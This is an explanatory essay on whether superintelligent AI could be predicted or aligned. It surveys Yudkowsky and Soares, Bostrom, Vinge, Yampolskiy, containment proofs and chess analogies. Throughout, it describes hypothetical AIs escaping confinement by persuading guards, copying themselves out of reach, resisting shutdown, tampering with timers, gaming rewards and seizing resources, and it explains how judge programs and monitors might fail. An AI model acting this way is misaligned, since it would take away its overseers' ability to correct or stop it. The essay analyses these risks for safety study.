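# Superintelligent AI: whether humans could predict it, and whether it could be aligned before it escapes control

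## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Versions of the argument that superintelligent AI could end human control of the future, or human life itself, go back to the 1950s. In outline, the argument is that companies are trying to build machines that think much better than people do, and that people could not predict what such a machine would do, might not survive a first failure long enough to learn from it, and have little control, with current methods, over what it would aim at. The best-known recent version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. If anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's techniques, they write, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

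Superintelligence here means an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. The chess program Stockfish does not qualify, because it beats every human at chess but can do nothing else. A superintelligence would have a similar lead in chemistry, military planning, persuasion and the design of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes set a much higher bar. The AI policy writer Kraus (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that they also speak of a machine "smarter than humanity collectively". A machine that outthinks any single scientist might still lose to eight billion people aided by other machines.

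Alignment means making an AI pursue aims that its makers and humanity can accept, and misalignment is the failure to do so. If a hospital uses an AI to shorten its waiting list, an aligned system gets patients treated sooner, while a misaligned one might shorten the list by discouraging sick people from registering. Loss of control is a further step, in which humans can no longer correct, stop or replace a system that resists them. The hospital can repair a misaligned AI if it can switch it off, but if the AI has copied itself to computers that nobody at the hospital knows about, the copies will keep running.

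Saying that an AI has "aims" need not imply that it has feelings. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the chess engine Stockfish as wanting to win, but only in the sense that it defends its pieces, lays traps and wins.

### The five premises

Laid out step by step, the argument has five premises:

1. Someone will build a superintelligence.
2. Humans cannot foresee how it will behave.
3. The first failure to align it may be final.
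4. By default, its aims will be wrong.
5. A superintelligence with wrong aims leads to catastrophe.

Engineers usually make a dangerous thing safe either by calculating beforehand how it will behave or by building it, watching it fail and fixing it. The second premise rules out calculating how a superintelligent AI will behave, and the third rules out fixing it after it fails. So someone who accepts that alignment is hard and that failure would be terrible can still expect things to go well if they reject the second or third premise.

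Sceptics about AI reject the first premise, that superintelligence will be built. *IABIED Book Review* (named after the initials of Yudkowsky and Soares's book) reports that some think the human brain is too difficult to replicate, and others think superintelligence is too distant to be worth attention. Kraus lists three grounds for Yudkowsky and Soares's opposite view: company executives openly plan to build superintelligence and stand to profit from it, AI could speed up its own development by automating AI research, and no law of physics makes biological brains the best possible thinkers. The last ground shows only that superintelligence is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares also want the premise to be false, since they propose an international treaty to shut down research that could lead to superintelligence.

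The second premise has a strong reading and a weak one. The strong reading is that nobody can say anything useful about what a superintelligence would do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) rejects this in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argues that if designers succeed in giving a machine a stable goal, observers can predict that it will pursue that goal. A machine copied from a human brain may keep some human motives. Machines with very different goals would also have reasons to take the same intermediate steps, such as staying in existence. The weak reading is that people can predict the outcome but not the individual moves, as when an amateur playing the chess program Stockfish expects to lose without knowing how.

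The argument needs the weak reading, because the fifth premise is itself a prediction. Critics doubt that anyone can be sure about the outcome of something they cannot predict. *IABIED Book Review* answers with a lottery analogy in which someone who has no idea which number will come up can still be very confident that their own ticket will lose. The analogy works if good outcomes are as rare among the possible outcomes as winning tickets are among all tickets. The fourth premise is about whether they are, so the confidence comes from that premise and not from ignorance alone.

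Yudkowsky calls the situation in the third premise the "first critical try", meaning the first time an AI able to disempower humanity is running. People who expect AI to improve in small steps, including Kraus, doubt that there will be such a distinct moment. Kraus finds it unclear why a sharp line should separate systems weak enough to study safely from the first ones strong enough to be a point of no return, and without that line each generation of AI might help to align the next.

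According to *IABIED Book Review*, informed critics most often attack the fourth premise. The optimists it calls singularitarians agree that superintelligence is near and would be immensely powerful, but they think alignment is easy enough that the result will be abundance. Against the fifth premise, Kraus observes that intelligence is not the same as power, and that a hostile machine would face secured laboratories, other AI systems watching its output, and perhaps billions of capable AI agents with no interest in helping it. A small group, the AI successionists, accepts that humans might die out but denies that this would be bad, because the machines would be our successors.

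### How developers train a model

Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots, in two main stages. The model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, arranged in a repetitive mathematical structure. In the first stage, pretraining, it processes trillions of words of text, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word fragment). The training program then computes a loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. An algorithm called gradient descent shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this for months. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers or carries out tasks. People or programs score the results, for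 example by checking whether code passes its tests, and the algorithm shifts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more probable.

Developers choose the training text, the model's structure and the scoring rule, but they never enter a goal directly. They can also describe the character they want and reward answers that fit it, but the description affects the model only through the same small changes to its weights. Nobody can tell by reading the 500 billion weights what those changes have produced. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted".

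A scoring rule also does not determine which goal a system ends up with. *IABIED Book Review* describes a 2022 experiment with a video game called CoinRun. Researchers rewarded an AI for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When they later moved the coin to random places, the AI still ran to the end of the level and rarely got the coin. "Go to the coin" and "go to the end" had earned identical rewards, so training did not favour the first over the second. The difference between the two goals showed only under distribution shift, a change between the conditions of training and those of use.

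Moving the coin around during training should work well in CoinRun. It is less clear how to do the same for a real opportunity to overpower humanity, the situation that matters most here, because developers can stage only imitations of it. Still, CoinRun is a toy environment, so it shows that this kind of gap can occur but gives little evidence of how often it occurs in large models trained on human writing.

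Yudkowsky (2006) wrote in a draft book chapter that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program performs even multiplication, but that engineers can still make chips that multiply reliably because they restrict themselves to designs they understand. Civil engineers likewise can design a particular bridge to carry a 30-ton truck, with a margin for error, without being able to predict whether any random structure would. On this reading, the second premise is largely a criticism of design methods. A superintelligence built to a well-understood design would be predictable in whatever respects the design guaranteed.

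### The orthogonality thesis

The fourth premise is true only if a machine can be highly intelligent and still pursue a worthless or terrible goal. Bostrom named this idea the orthogonality thesis. It is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. In deliberately silly examples, he imagines a superintelligence that cares only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or about the number of paperclips in the universe.

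The case for the thesis depends on Bostrom's use of "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Such skill can serve one goal as well as another. Bostrom allows some exceptions, but they leave the main claim intact. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind that can rewrite itself and badly wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long.

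The main philosophical objection is that a truly intelligent being would understand what is worth doing and would therefore be moved to do it. David Hume's theory that beliefs never motivate anyone without some desire would defeat this objection, but Bostrom does not rely on it. He replies that even if some moral truths motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains normally, except those that fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over a twinge on Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

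A sand-counter that reflected well enough to notice its goal was arbitrary would have a reason to drop it only if it already cared about not being arbitrary. Yudkowsky's chapter illustrates this with the insect-like monsters on old science-fiction covers that carry off human women. Someone defending the artist might say that advanced insects would re-engineer themselves to find soft skin attractive, but an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change. The argument seems right for a mind whose goals are fixed before it starts to reflect, but human goals are often vaguer than that.

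The orthogonality thesis is weaker than people on both sides sometimes think. It concerns only what is possible, and a superintelligence devoted to human welfare is as possible as one devoted to paperclips. Bostrom adds that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a machine any particular goal. To show that a superintelligence will have terrible aims by default, and not just that it could, Yudkowsky and Soares need two more claims, which *IABIED Book Review* separates: that human values are a tiny fraction of all possible goals, and that present training methods are bad at instilling them. A critic can accept the orthogonality thesis and still reject either claim, for example by arguing that training on human writing pulls a model towards human values from the start.

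### Decisive advantage and takeoff

The fifth premise depends on how much power a misaligned AI could gather, and how quickly. A decisive strategic advantage is a position from which an AI, or a group of AIs, could disempower humanity if it tried. Bostrom's original definition, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, was stricter and required enough advantage for complete world domination. A catastrophe needs less than that, since an AI could destroy civilisation and itself in the same attack without ever dominating the world. The advantage needed also depends on the era. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

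The usual historical example is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states of millions. Readers of Bostrom's book debated it in the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). One objected that the Spanish owed much of their success to diseases they had brought by accident, and another that local rebels had joined them in large numbers. A third replied years later that an AI could use human allies too, and might win what looked like a war between human factions.

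In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that the answer depended on the speed of change. He calculated that a project with a billion-dollar budget that became 1,000 times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries. But if a resource such as AI research capacity abruptly became far more valuable, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. Without such rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

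Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It would be slow if AI systems took fifteen years to go from matching ordinary engineers to outperforming everyone, and fast if they took a week. A fast takeoff would leave rivals and governments almost no time to respond.

### From Good to Yudkowsky and Soares

In 1951, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012). The mathematician I. J. Good described how machines could overtake people. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed humans in every such activity could design better machines than humans can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine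 would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

Most of the debate now concerns that proviso, but Good supported building the machine. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most writers date to 1965, opens by declaring that human survival depends on building one early. Good thought it more likely than not that this would happen within the twentieth century.

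In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) described the arrival of superhuman intelligence as a point where "our models must be discarded", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also argued that nobody could keep such a mind locked up. He compared it to a person shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years by the prisoner's own clock, the prisoner would find helpful advice to give the masters that also led to escape. Vinge called a merely faster mind "weakly" superhuman and thought a "strongly" superhuman one would differ in kind. A dog's mind, he suggested, might never reach a human insight even if it ran at great speed for a thousand years. He admitted that he had only analogies for what would happen after superhuman intelligence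 arrived.

In his essays of the 2000s, Yudkowsky turned these worries into a claim about AI design. He wrote in the 2006 chapter that human minds occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds, and that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. He imagined researchers accumulating algorithms that worked, without understanding the whole system, and wrongly believing that the result would be friendly. Critics now describe the training of language models in much the same way. In late 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson online about whether AI would be able to improve its own capabilities very quickly, and the exchange was later collected under both their names.

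Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. The Oxford Martin School's notice of the book, also titled *Superintelligence* (2014), compares humanity's prospects with those of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas themselves. It adds that humans, unlike gorillas, have the advantage of making the first move.

By 2022 Yudkowsky had stopped expecting humanity to use that move well. On April Fool's Day he announced, only ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". That year he also published a long list of reasons why advanced AI would kill everyone, and traced most of the danger to the need to succeed on the first critical try. He wrote that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, so he did not claim that alignment was impossible. The 2025 book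 presented this case to a general audience and proposed the treaty as the remedy.

As of October 2026, no company has built a superintelligent system as defined above. Businesses are developing more autonomous and goal-directed AI agents because these might be useful and profitable, as Kraus noted in December 2025. Incidents in 2026 have shown that far weaker AI systems can already be hard to keep within set limits.

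## The view that a smarter agent's actions cannot be predicted

Some writers treat the second premise, that humans cannot foresee how a superintelligence will behave, as something they can prove. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof that takes one paragraph. Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and by unpredictability he means that people cannot "precisely and consistently predict" which specific actions a system will take to reach its objectives, even if they know its final goals. His proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

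1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions as a superintelligence is as smart as it is.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. So the supposition is false, and no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof shows only that nobody can predict every decision a smarter agent makes in time to act on the predictions. When Yampolskiy published the paper in a journal in 2020, he added a subtitle that includes the word "all", *On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent*. It follows only that everyone will get at least one decision wrong, and Yampolskiy accepts that people can still do better than chance.

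### What the proof leaves open

Suppose a superintelligent doctor treats a thousand patients, and an ordinary doctor correctly predicts its prescriptions for 980 of them because most have common infections with a standard treatment. The machine can still be the better doctor, because it can prescribe better in the other 20 cases. A hospital would want the machine for those 20 cases, but one of its prescriptions in them could be dangerous.

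A pharmacist in the same hospital might be unable to predict any of the machine's prescriptions but still know that no patient will receive a drug the hospital does not stock. The pharmacist can predict the decisions that matter most from what the machine has access to, without knowing how it thinks. The prediction fails if the machine finds a way to order drugs from elsewhere.

The proof also does not take time into account. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) quotes Alan Turing's 1948 observation that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and eraser can carry out any computation. For a language model with 500 billion weights, working out each word by hand would take about a trillion multiplications and additions, or some 32,000 years at one per second. The person would get the right word without becoming any smarter. A computer can do the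 same work in a moment, so developers can find out what a model will do with a particular input by running a copy of it in a sealed test, but they still have to guess which inputs it will receive later.

*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* tries to repair the proof by arguing that a more intelligent agent has a more accurate internal model of the world, so a less intelligent predictor would have to reproduce that model using a worse one. A predictor might make up for this with a simpler or faster method, but the essay finds this implausible because training also pushes capable agents towards speed and efficiency, and artificial networks already run much faster than brains. That is a good reason to doubt that a human could keep up with a superintelligence in real time, but it does not apply to the sealed test. The comparison of world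 models would also rule out predictions that people can already make. Someone who knows no chemistry can often predict which train a brilliant chemist will take to work, because predicting one action requires only the knowledge relevant to that action. The essay's claim that prediction gets gradually harder as systems improve is more convincing, and it does not need a proof by contradiction.

Finally, people can often check a decision they could not have found. Hardly anyone could factor 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 by hand, but anyone patient enough can confirm that it equals 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287. If a superintelligence has to submit its plans for approval, the people approving them must be able to evaluate them, which may take much less skill than inventing them.

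Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", although he thinks people can still make AI safer. His proof does not establish that impossibility. A machine that plays one of ten harmless tunes can be unpredictable and still completely safe, so he would also have to show that the unpredicted actions include harmful ones. He does claim that most of the paths to any desirable state of the world are unsafe, which would complete the proof, but he gives no argument for it.

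### Bayesian surprise

Yampolskiy proposes to measure unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, a quantity that Itti and Baldi define in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, a study of where people look while watching videos. An observer begins with a probability P(H) for each hypothesis H about the world. After seeing some data D, the observer updates it to P(H | D). The surprise is the distance between the two sets of beliefs:

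S(D) = Σ P(H | D) × log₂ [P(H | D) / P(H)]

The sum runs over all the hypotheses, and becomes an integral if they form a continuous range. Itti and Baldi call the unit of surprise a "wow". Suppose a warehouse manager thinks there is a 90% chance that a new AI plans its deliveries to save time and a 10% chance that it plans them to save fuel. The AI then picks a slow, cheap route that is 81 times as likely if it is saving fuel. The manager's probabilities change to 10% for time and 90% for fuel, and the surprise is about 2.5 wows.

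The formula measures how much an observer learns, not how badly the observer predicts. Itti and Baldi point out that a stream of randomly coloured pixels soon stops being surprising, although nobody can guess the next pixel. This difference is a particular problem for Yampolskiy because his definition covers the case where people already know the system's goals. If the manager is certain that the AI is brilliant and wants to save fuel, an ingenious route that nobody would have guessed may barely change those beliefs and so score close to zero.

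*Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* found a similar gap in an experiment. Shannon surprisal, which depends only on how improbable an event was, predicted listeners' ratings of how unpredictable a sequence sounded. Bayesian surprise predicted them much less well, though according to the study, another way of calculating it might do better. Listening to sounds is very different from forecasting an AI's decisions, but surprisal seems closer to what Yampolskiy wants to measure. Surprisal also has the same form as the training loss in the previous section.

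He also suggests a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system. The rule leaves out the kind of task the system is doing, which can matter more than the gap.

### Cognitive uncontainability

An agent is cognitively uncontainable if humans cannot list its options in advance, because it searches among possibilities they do not consider. This would usually be because the agent is smarter than they are. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives two reasons why intelligence alone does not determine whether an agent is uncontainable.

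One is that some tasks are too small to hide anything. A perfect player of noughts and crosses, however intelligent, can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, because people can play that game perfectly too. (The article adds that this holds only while the machine is confined to the game. A machine that got onto the internet could pay a bystander to punch its opponent.)

A system weaker than humans overall may also surprise them by searching a part of a rich problem that they rarely look at. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case. Designers want an agent to finish a video game and reward it for its score, and the agent discovers odd behaviour that earns far more points than finishing would. The agent can do this without understanding the game better than its designers, by trying things they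 would never have thought worth trying. Unpredictability can therefore cause trouble long before anyone builds a superintelligence. Yampolskiy's proof does not explain this kind of unpredictability, because it applies only to systems smarter than people.

Arbital calls uncontainability strong when the agent uses facts that humans do not know, so that they would not recognise its plan as good even if they saw it. People in the 11th century could have understood cooling a house with river water, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they lacked the physics needed to see why it would work. This limits how far people can rely on checking an AI's plans. They can check a multiplication because they already know the rules, but a new machine or drug may depend on facts that only the AI knows. People in the 11th century could still have tested an air conditioner by switching it on and feeling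 the cold air, but trying out an AI's plan is a poor way to check it if the plan might be a trap.

An AI probably has more room for strong surprises in some fields than in others. Yampolskiy quotes the argument that chemistry is understood well enough for people to be confident that no mind, however clever, could turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Human psychology is much less well understood, and the tricks that work on people have often been surprising. A guard could therefore be fairly sure that a superintelligence will not make gold this way, but would have less reason to be sure that it will not persuade him to release it. Another reason to expect surprises is historical. People in the 10th century could not have contained people with 20th-century knowledge, though both belonged to the same species, and it would be odd if the present generation were the first to know all the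 relevant laws of nature.

### The argument from computability

A different argument, based on the halting problem, is that even a perfect computer could not predict a smarter agent's actions. Turing showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever. Alfonseca and colleagues use this result to show that no general procedure can determine whether a program will harm people.

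Suppose there were such a procedure, called Harm, that always determined correctly whether running program R on input D would harm people. For any program T and input I, we could build a program called HaltHarm that runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then carries out an attack if T finishes. HaltHarm would harm people if and only if T halts on I, so running Harm on HaltHarm would show whether T halts. Since this would work for every T and I, Harm would solve the halting problem. Harm cannot exist, because no procedure can solve that problem.

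For example, T might search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it found one. Deciding whether the combined program is dangerous would then require settling Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have worked on since 1742. Very small programs can be hard to predict too. Alfonseca and colleagues cite a machine with five internal states that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops.

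The same conclusion follows from Rice's theorem of 1953, under which no general procedure can decide whether a program's behavior has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Being superintelligent is such a property, so Alfonseca and colleagues add that people may not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived.

These theorems are about arbitrary programs. To apply them to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it must be able to simulate any program and that its input is as complex as the state of the world. Most of the criticism concerns these assumptions.

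### Programs built so that people can check them

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge a month after the paper, argues that engineers need to judge only the program in front of them. Yudkowsky's multiplying chips illustrated the same point earlier. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers have formally verified that an operating system does what its specification requires, and they could in principle build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. CSER also turns Turing's remark around by pointing out that a person with a pencil could carry out any program, but people choose what to compute for reasons, and nobody calls them unpredictable in principle just because they could run any program.

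The reply seems correct about what the theorem shows. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply and answered that verification works only for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, while people want superintelligence for problems like epidemics and climate change. That may well be true, but it is a claim about engineering that the halting problem does not support. CSER itself warns that complex programs may still be unpredictable in practice.

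Alfonseca and colleagues require a control system to stop every harmful run and allow all others. A more cautious system could give up some usefulness for safety by rejecting any program it cannot show to be safe. It would reject the Goldbach program at once, because that program contains an attack, but it would also reject many harmless programs. No theorem rules out such a system, though it is an open question whether any program it approved would be capable enough to be useful.

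Melo and colleagues sketch how engineers might build a system with guarantees. They accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but they show that engineers can combine components and operations already proved to have a property into an unlimited number of larger systems that also have it. They mainly emphasize ensuring that the system always stops. A standard neural network does, because it performs a fixed amount of calculation for each output. In theory, engineers could then test it on every possible input, although an input of just 300 bits, or about 38 characters of text, has around 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values. A method that needs less computation is to pass every output through a "judge" program, which replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless default.

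The guarantee depends on the judge, and it is of little use if the judge cannot understand the output, as when an 11th-century householder is shown a sketch of an unfamiliar machine. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. They also note that the guarantee can fail when developers run a model in a loop to make it an agent, because the judge considers one output at a time and the loop may never end. They propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. Developers would have to design all this in from the start, whereas today they train a model first and look for its properties afterwards.

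A system that rewrites its own code raises a further problem. In a single-author preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that people can in principle check one fixed, finite system, though this may take impractically long. The preprint uses Rice's theorem to show that, for some ways of rewriting code, no general procedure can tell whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting safety guarantee.

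The conclusion goes further than the theorem, for the reason CSER gave. A translation program could rewrite its vocabulary every night but have no access to the timer that switches it off after an hour. Its computations would keep changing, but it would always stop within the hour. Gumbau Mezquita reasonably counts such designs as sacrificing generality, but the sacrifice may be small. The harder part is preventing a system from tampering with the timer when it understands its own hardware better than its makers do.

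### Whether prediction is the most basic problem

In an essay for a contest on AI risk, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claim that prediction is a more basic problem than alignment and may be unsolvable. They argue that all safety research aims to make AI systems produce outcomes within some target set, such as those in which humanity survives. Knowing that a system will do so requires predicting whether its actions will lead to an outcome in that set.

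Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the reply that knowing a system's goals is enough to predict its actions, because they think it assumes the knowledge it is supposed to provide. If a "goal" is only a summary of what the system tends to do, people must already be able to predict its behaviour to know its goal. If a goal is something the system learned in training, people cannot be sure what it learned, as with the AI in CoinRun. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a goal written directly into the machine would solve the problem, but regard this as a technological fantasy.

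They argue that the problem is insoluble because no intelligent system can be certain how its deliberation will turn out before it has deliberated. Deliberation here means weighing the reasons for and against an action. If there were a fairly simple procedure for predicting with certainty whether a system would act safely, a sufficiently intelligent system could run it on itself and know the result of its deliberation without deliberating. That would contradict their claim, so they conclude that no such procedure can exist.

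Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that the claim about deliberation rests on intuition. The argument also applies only to predictions made with certainty, and people often predict their own decisions with high confidence, for example that they will not have ice cream for dinner. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore concede that their argument rules out only provable safety, not probable safety. The argument also does not apply where every available choice is acceptable. A machine choosing between three taps cannot know in advance which one it will pick, but if all three give clean water, its makers can be certain that the water will be clean.

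People who hold this view are reluctant to rely on probabilities when the stakes are this high, and want predictions with a provable margin of error. This is a reasonable demand for a system that acts often. A system that makes a million decisions a day, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, would take 1,000 days on average to cause one.

They also appeal to the good regulator theorem, a 1970 result in control theory, which they take to mean that a controller must have the same structure as the system it controls. A controller for a superintelligence would then be about as complex as the superintelligence, and would need predicting just as much. This reading seems too strong, because a controller may need to model only what it has to keep within limits. A fuse, for example, protects a house by responding to the size of the current, so it works even with faulty appliances invented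 after it was fitted.

Alignment requires predicting certain properties of a system, but not its every action. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that predicting every output is unnecessary and would defeat the purpose of having the system. It might be useful, for example, to predict that the system will never resist being switched off, or that it will not deceive its operators. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It claims that aligning a system requires predicting either its behaviour or its goals, and that because the behaviour of very intelligent systems cannot be predicted, developers would have to predict their goals. They could try to produce a predictable goal through training, look for the goal inside the network, or infer it from tests in a secure setting.

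The proofs above do not show that these methods must fail. But a property such as never resisting shutdown covers situations that nobody has tested, including those in which resistance would succeed. The essay adds that the prediction must become more accurate as the system becomes more capable, because a stronger system will pursue a slightly wrong goal further. A hospital AI that gives slightly too much weight to keeping the waiting list short may do no harm if it can only move appointments. If it controlled the whole health service, the same error could keep large numbers of sick people from ever registering.

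## The view that its actions are hidden but its results can be foreseen

A club chess player facing a grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's next move but can be fairly sure who will win. Many people who fear superintelligence think humanity would be in the same position, unable to predict all of a superintelligence's decisions but not ignorant of how things will end. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind after Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a story about a mind greater than his own. The term means being unsure which actions a smarter agent will take but fairly sure that they will achieve its goal.

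### The chess example

The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, puts numbers on this. If the stronger player leads by D rating points, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Two equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. A player who trails by 800 points should therefore expect to take about one point from a hundred games. Even if that player could guess half of the opponent's moves, the chance of guessing forty in a row would be about one in a trillion.

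This confidence depends on the opponent's skill. If both players picked their moves by rolling dice, nobody could predict either the moves or the winner. Arbital separates uncertainty about the moves from uncertainty about the winner with a thought experiment about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you write down a probability for every legal move. An imaginary program called RandomBlue then plays by drawing moves at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue.

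The difference is clearest after a surprise. Suppose the program gives away its queen, a move you gave a 1% chance. If the program is Deep Blue, you should now expect to lose sooner, because it compared that move with all the others and probably saw something you missed. If it is RandomBlue, you should expect to win sooner, because it randomly chose a move that you rightly thought was bad.

Someone's beliefs about the result of a chess game can go beyond their beliefs about the moves, even though the moves determine the result, because nobody can work out everything that follows from the rules. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a MIRI research agenda, describe a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball from one of two chutes. Someone can know exactly how the machine is built and still not know which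 chute the ball will come out of. Soares and Fallenstein call this logical uncertainty. A stronger chess player has less of it, so its surprising moves are evidence about consequences that the weaker player has not worked out.

### Vinge's Principle

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the idea behind Yampolskiy's proof to design. In any field too complicated for perfect play, anyone who approves the design of a smarter system must do so without knowing exactly what it will observe, think or do. This is true of human engineers and of an AI that designs its own successor.

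The designer therefore has to try to show that any action the system takes will meet some condition, rather than list its future actions and check each one. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win because they had written the procedure it used to search through possible games and choose between them. Developers of language models have no such procedure to read, since they never enter a goal directly.

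The condition is also harder to state for a more capable system. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that engineers could use existing methods to verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. An AI general running a whole war would be much harder to verify, because it would have more freedom and could invent strategies nobody had planned for.

An AI that required mathematical proof before approving its successor would face another problem. It might try to argue that the successor uses the same logic, that this logic is sound, and that anything the successor proves is therefore true. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent logical system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. The AI therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true, and it cannot prove this of a successor with the same logic either. Soares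 and Fallenstein report partial solutions in simplified models and add that many of these obstacles reappear in early attempts to use probabilities instead of proofs. Human engineers usually settle for strong evidence, and perhaps an AI could too, but then one generation's mistakes might pass to the next.

### What chess supplies and the world may not

In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the chess example to AI in general. They argue that the smarter AIs are, the easier it becomes to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". In chess everyone knows the players' goal. If we don't know an AI's goal, we can predict only that the AI will achieve it, just as a passenger with the best taxi driver in the world can be confident of arriving without knowing where.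 The prediction also assumes that the AI has a steady goal, but a capable AI might pursue several goals at once or change its mind, as people often do.

Chess is also zero-sum: if Deep Blue wins, Kasparov must lose. But an AI whose goal was to prove theorems could succeed completely without harming anyone, so a forecast that an AI will achieve its goal does not by itself imply that humanity will lose.

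The rules and the board are fixed too, which limits how either player can win. Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. This could not have happened in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant. A clever planner has more ways to succeed in an open world, which makes its success easier to predict, but the side effects become harder to foresee.

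Finally, Elo ratings come from past games, and humanity has no record of games against a superintelligence, so nobody knows what D would be. The size of the lead matters, since a lead of 100 points gives an expected score of only 0.64. Skill also counts for less where luck has more influence, and chaos may limit how far ahead any planner can predict.

### Predicting results without knowing the goal

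Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. It is meant to let people foresee some results of an AI's actions without knowing its goal. A robot that fetches coffee and a robot that makes paperclips both fail if someone destroys them, so both have a reason to avoid destruction. Bostrom lists five such means: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Later writers often group them as power.

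Arbital illustrates the idea with a giant alien machine. Someone who found superconducting cables in it could guess that they carried electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Bostrom's more worrying example is an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. More matter and energy would let it calculate more digits, and people might interfere with it. It would therefore have a reason to take the resources people use and to remove anyone who threatened it.

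If this argument is right, people can roughly predict the results of a superintelligence's actions. The main philosophical criticism is that showing an action would be useful to an AI is not enough to show that the AI would take it.

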